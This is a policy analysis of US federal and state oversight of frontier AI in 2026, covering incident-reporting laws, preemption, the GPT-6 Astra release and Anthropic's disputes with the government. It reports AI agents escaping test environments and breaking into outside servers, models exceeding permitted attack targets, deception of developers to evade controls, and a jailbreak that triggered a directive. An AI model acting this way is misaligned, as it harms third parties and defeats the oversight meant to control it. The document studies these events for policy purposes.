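Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compared the California and New York laws with the June draft in Congress, noted that the state definitions of an incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, except when a model deceives its developer to get round controls. Many of the summer's break-ins hurt nobody, so the 15-day reporting deadline may not have applied to them. The July FRONTIER Act counts loss of control as an incident in itself, so it would probably have covered an agent that escaped from a test and entered a stranger's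 server.

### From voluntary practice to legal duty

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they build national standards and industry best practice into their safety frameworks, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A voluntary federal arrangement can therefore become binding when a company writes the resulting standards into its framework.

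If Northfield grew large enough for SB 53 to apply in full, it might promise in its framework to give the federal testing centre every new model 30 days before release. Giving the centre only five days could then break California law, though it would carry no penalty under the testing agreement alone. Northfield could still remove the promise, but it would have to publish and justify the change. If its competitors all kept theirs, an insurer or a jury might ask why Northfield had not.

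This also gives Northfield's lawyers a reason to write "where appropriate" after every promise.

California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's incident reporting rules if the document is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the document then breaks state law if it doesn't comply with it. The voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 could gain legal force this way, but only if the state judged it strict enough.

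### What federal preemption would change

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do that.

Supporters of preemption object that a developer could have to follow as many as fifty sets of rules for one model. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) made this case for a national framework. The concern is reasonable, although only three states have such laws so far and their duties overlap heavily. A company can write one framework for all three, and meeting New York's 72-hour deadline would usually meet California's 15-day deadline too.

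Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption clause to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover, and Capitol Releases reported that the campaign group Public Knowledge went from opposing the draft to endorsing the July bill.

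Even the narrower clause targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. In return, the July bill would have created similar federal duties, which state attorneys general could have chosen to help enforce. This would have been a poor exchange if Congress gave the new under secretary too few staff, because the states could not have made their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reports.

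None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. This matters most in California, where a November report that Newsom commissioned recommended giving the state power to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations starting in January.

### Statute or cooperation

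A law would outlast a change of president unless Congress repealed it. Biden's compulsory reporting lasted less than fifteen months, and the testing centre's priorities changed under the next president. A law would also bind Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that independent monitoring cannot reach every company without legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained in a coalition letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Only a law can give testers a general power to refuse a release.

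Continuity is the least certain of these benefits, because the National AI Advisory Committee was established by statute and still appears to be dormant. Fixed budgets, deadlines and publication duties would make such a body harder to neglect.

Voluntary work is faster than legislation. Zuckerberg's idea for the accord became a signed document in about a week, while Congress has discussed the testing centre since 2024. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supported the FRONTIER Act while saying that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He objected to making detailed rules hard to change, which a statute can avoid by leaving them to a regulator.

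A better reason for caution is that binding duties could make companies less candid. Anthropic voluntarily gave government testers internal documents and unprotected models. If the same testers could block a release, Northfield's engineers might send every answer through a lawyer and supply only what the statute listed, which could leave the regulator with less information despite its stronger right to it.

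Bank supervision suggests that this loss is at least partly avoidable. Federal examiners work inside the largest American banks, and a bank can show them legally privileged documents without giving up the privilege against anyone else. But supervisors with access and power do not always act in time. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.

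Compulsory model access and incident reporting are easier to defend than compulsory approval. To approve or refuse a model, an official has to decide how much hacking ability is too much, using scores that depend heavily on the choice of tests, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A law can require a company to hand over its model without settling that question.

The government already holds some of the evidence that would help. The testing centre could publish how many days it had with each model, how often developers refused its requests, and how many serious flaws remained at release. Even one case of a company releasing a model despite a serious warning would greatly strengthen the argument for a power to refuse release. If companies nearly always delayed release and fixed the problem, that would suggest cooperation works much better than its critics believe.

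State laws will also allow a comparison between binding and voluntary duties. From January 2027, New York's reports can show whether companies disclose incidents faster under a deadline, though only for the kinds of incident the law covers. In 2028, Illinois will require audits of some of the companies that promised to hire auditors under the accord. If the compulsory audits find failures that the voluntary ones missed, that will be good evidence for a statute. If developers also stop giving federal testers models without safeguards once the fines begin, Congress will be able to gauge how much compulsion reduces voluntary cooperation.

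## What happens when one new model is released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a month after the government finished its classified testing framework. The public record of this release is fuller than that of Anthropic's 9 November release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but nearly all of it comes from OpenAI.

### From the first warning to the launch

OpenAI first warned on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published at the launch, confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work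 out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

| 2026 | Step | Record | Who could have delayed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 August | OpenAI decides that it cannot rule out Critical ability, and announces this | Documented | OpenAI, under its own policy |
| August | OpenAI pauses Astra | Reported | OpenAI |
| Before launch | Federal agencies test Astra | Unknown from official notices | The testers had no such power. The administration might have used export controls |
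| Before launch | The UK institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation company, test Astra's alignment | Documented | OpenAI |
| Before launch | OpenAI strengthens its safeguards | Documented | OpenAI |
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations gets Astra | Documented, but not how far officials helped to choose them | OpenAI, or the administration through export controls |
| Following days | Paying users and developers get Astra | Announced by OpenAI | The same |

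The government's part is the hardest to trace. OpenAI had a testing agreement with CAISI, and officials had shown OpenAI the new framework on 4 August. But CAISI published no report on Astra, the NSA's test is classified, and the government has not named any model that went through the framework. The White House announced that the framework was ready but did not disclose when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Official notices therefore do not show whether the NSA tested Astra, which version the agencies received or how long they had it.

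Agencies that received Astra on the day of the warning would have had 27 days with it before the launch, close to the order's maximum of 30. They could also have started later, or earlier with an unfinished version.

If the NSA did test Astra, the model very probably counted as "covered". *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and a threshold that excluded such a model would be hard to defend. A perfect score also means that the benchmark has become too easy, because a model even better at hacking would get the same result. The government therefore has good reason to keep harder tests of its own.

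### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful hacking, whether a user asks for it or the model does it against the company's wishes. It also isolated its internal systems more strictly and encrypted checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. No federal agency has published anything showing whether its testers prompted these changes.

The company also built a new test after one of its models broke into Hugging Face during the summer. The test gives a model a hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Astra did so 0% of the time.

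That is a large improvement, but a score of zero does not prove that the true rate is zero. If a model passes *n* independent attempts without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% after 100 attempts. OpenAI also designed the test itself, so the test may have missed other ways an agent could misbehave.

### Who chose the early users

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. On 3 September, a limited set of organisations received the model without its most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI planned to give those functions to a group of testers first and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

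Between 25 June and 17 September, officials sent messages clearing trusted partners for unnamed models, some of which may have included Astra. If the first organisations to get Astra were its trusted partners, they had it only days before paying customers did, which was too little time for a utility such as Lakeside to repair much. Defenders still kept part of their advantage because the public did not get the most advanced functions.

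Anthropic sorted its users differently in November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's own verification programmes. In most of its applications, Fable passes suspicious questions about hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8, and those about biology to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

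On 30 November, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector through Amazon's cloud for government customers (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Under the June order, the government helps a developer choose which defenders get a model early, but in this case Anthropic was apparently deciding which government teams qualified.

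### What reached the public

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has sections on the UK institute's tests of Astra's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. No American agency has published comparable findings.

OpenAI has also changed the report since the launch. According to its log (OpenAI, 2026), it added results from updated alignment tests on 22 September and an appendix on "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra, on 29 September. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 are a reason to test each new product, even one built on an existing model, but the June order concerns the release of models.

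Outsiders cannot always check the results a company publishes. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's report, partly because those results depended on the company's internal testing software. A government tester with access to the model could repeat such a test and publish the score without releasing the software.

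### Who could have stopped it

OpenAI could have held Astra back, and it had paused the model a month before the release, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). But OpenAI writes the policy behind that decision and can rewrite it. California law allows the state to fine a large developer for breaking the developer's own published framework, although a fine comes after the release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements this law will affect AI governance across the country.

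Neither CAISI nor the NSA had a veto, and the White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force did not exist yet. The administration did have export controls, which it had already used against Anthropic.

Export controls restrict sending sensitive technology abroad and can also restrict sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. On about 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, the administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Simula, this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, but disputed that the government's security concern justified the directive.

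Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations in late June. Fable returned around 1 July with a new filter. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the filter blocks the jailbreak technique that prompted the directive in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic can make this harder by closing the accounts of people who keep trying.

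The government had thus taken a frontier model off the market for nearly three weeks without a licensing law. It acted after the release and over a particular flaw, so it was not exercising a general power to approve models. But the government could presumably have tried the same with Astra. A developer might struggle to fight such a directive in court. If the directive rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the normal rules for judicial review of agency decisions would not apply.

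### The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of War. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The war secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which would limit military contractors' use of its products.

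Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. But it could have bought from one of Anthropic's competitors, and a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit does not suit a dispute over contract terms. In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the first Mythos model, Mowshowitz remarked that the government was trying to stop using Anthropic's products just as the company produced a model that could find flaws in almost any software.

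Security work between the two sides continued anyway. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tried Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. The official said it found flaws within hours, but did not claim that it could exploit them that quickly. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, said more dramatically that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's account is more cautious and probably safer to rely on. The exercise mainly tested the government's defences, but the agencies must also have learned a good deal about what Mythos could do.

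CAISI had also renegotiated its testing agreement with Anthropic by May, so there is little sign that the Pentagon's dispute stopped safety tests. The June directive is more likely to have interfered with them, because on its face it barred the UK institute's foreign staff from using the two models. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders asked the government to lift the directive. They argued that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that it was dangerous to take such tools away from defenders without a good reason.

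In September Anthropic left the UK institute out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. This was the first time it had done so, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The decision caused concern inside the institute and the British government, according to a Financial Times report cited by Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Connecting the decision to either American dispute would be a guess. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 includes testing by the UK institute, so the exclusion lasted for only one model.

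There is little sign that the June directive made Anthropic less candid with the American government. The company joined Gold Eagle, signed the accord and told the State Department about the false visa applications.

### Where the arrangements overlap

The testing centre and the NSA both assess hacking ability, and since May the centre has been able to work in classified settings too. A second test may catch what the first missed. But a company could have to prepare the same model for testing twice within a month, and the order does not specify what happens if the two teams disagree. For example, if the centre told Northfield that its model was no better at hacking than its competitors' models, but the NSA designated it as covered, Northfield would have to decide which finding to present to its customers.

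Reporting overlaps more. If Northfield's agent escaped from a test, found a previously unknown flaw in a pump controller and used it to enter Lakeside's network, the Super Intelligence Force would expect an incident report and Gold Eagle would want details of the flaw. CISA's older partnership with companies might want both. California could require another report if the company was large enough and someone was hurt. A single form sent to all of them would save time during an emergency.

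### What falls between them

Some risks are not clearly assigned to any federal tester. One is models' ability to act autonomously, which the NSA's test does not cover and Lutnick's 2025 instructions to the testing centre left out. Astra's safety report includes tests involving users under 18 and conversations about mental health, but the federal testing arrangements do not include a check of those results.

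Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and decided that the model had not crossed one of the company's own thresholds for autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026) objected to this decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Crossing a threshold for models that help build their successors could reasonably lead to tighter security, yet Anthropic alone decided whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed it.

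The biology results depend partly on guesses by graders and participants about how people would do without the model. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce one exercise's results without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The uplift studies in NIST's November draft would measure unaided performance directly, but the draft came out fifteen days after the release.

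The arrangements also miss some models. The framework leaves out open-weight models, and a developer without a testing agreement can release a model that no federal agency has seen. A developer with an agreement may still use a new model internally for weeks before anyone outside the company tests it, and the summer's break-ins happened before release.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that the capacity to test AI is growing more slowly than AI's abilities, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. He set up CAISI and now runs an AI company. Public tools would help with testing open-weight models and small developers' models, because anyone could run the tests. They would help less with testing for hacking abilities, because good tests of those need to stay secret.

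### The arrangements as of December 2026

The table includes structures that have ended. "Access" means what the arrangement lets its members or the government see.

| Structure | Legal form | Participants | Access | Output | Openness | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Public promises | 16 companies | Whatever companies share | Company reports | Text public | None, though the FTC may pursue deception | No formal end |
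| Reporting rule in Biden's order | Executive order using the Defense Production Act | Developers of very large models | Training plans, security and test results | Reports to Commerce | Reports not public | Compulsory reporting | Ended January 2025 |
| Testing centre's agreements | Voluntary agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Models before and after release | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Few results on American models | Cannot stop a release | Apparently active |
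| TRAINS taskforce | Group of federal agencies | Testing centre, NSA, CISA and others | Shared expertise and results | Joint tests | Closed | None over companies | Active in May 2026 |
| Homeland Security AI board | Advisory committee exempt from FACA | 22 executives, officials and experts | Members' knowledge | Framework for infrastructure | No guaranteed minutes | Advice | Ended March 2025 |
| Critical infrastructure partnership council | Advisory body exempt from FACA | Operators and agencies | Private threat information | Joint priorities | Closed | Advice | Ended March 2025 |
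| ANCHOR-CI | Homeland Security advisory councils | Operators and agencies | Private threat information | Advice to the secretary | Private discussions | Advice | Began July 2026 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Homeland Security board | Officials and outside experts | Evidence on past attacks | Incident reports | Published findings | No penalties | Lost its members January 2025 |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Committee required by statute | Companies, universities, nonprofits, unions | No models | Reports | Public meetings | Advice | Apparently dormant |
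| President's science council | Committee under an executive order | 13 members, mostly executives | No known model access | AI risk report due | FACA applies | Advice | Had not met by early November |
| NIST AI Consortium | Cooperative research agreements | Over 280 organisations | Members' expertise and data | Task groups on tests and templates | NIST clears most statements | None | Restarted in 2026 |
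| NIST guidance and draft standards | Voluntary documents | Anyone may comment | What commenters share | Risk framework, profiles, templates | Drafts public | Only if a law or contract adopts them | Active |
| AI Technology Evaluation | NIST testing programme | Developers and data suppliers | Submitted models | Leaderboard | Scores public | None | Began July 2026 |
| Classified test and framework | Executive order, voluntary for companies | NSA, Treasury, CISA, developers | Covered models for up to 30 days | Cleared trusted partners | Secret | No licensing power | At least partly in use |
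| Gold Eagle | Executive order, voluntary for companies | Treasury, other agencies, companies | Reports of software flaws | Ranked flaws | Few public details | Cannot order repairs | Began July 2026 |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | CISA partnership | Companies and agencies | Reports of attacks and weaknesses | AI playbook | Playbook public | None | Began 2021 |
| AI information sharing centre | Action Plan proposal | Homeland Security and operators | Threat warnings | None known | Undecided | None | Proposed July 2025 |
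| White House accord | Public promises | Six companies | Audits go to company boards | Deadlines for auditors and controls | Text public, audits private | None, though the FTC may pursue deception | First deadlines on 31 December |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential task force | Four leaders from federal agencies | Incident reports from developers | Dates for the accord | Closed | None of its own | Active until at least February 2027 |
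| California, New York and Illinois laws | State statutes | Large frontier developers | Incident reports, later audits in Illinois | Safety frameworks | Frameworks public | Fines | California's in force, the others from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Federal bills and a draft | Frontier developers | Models and company records | None yet | Proposals public | Would let the government block models | Not law |
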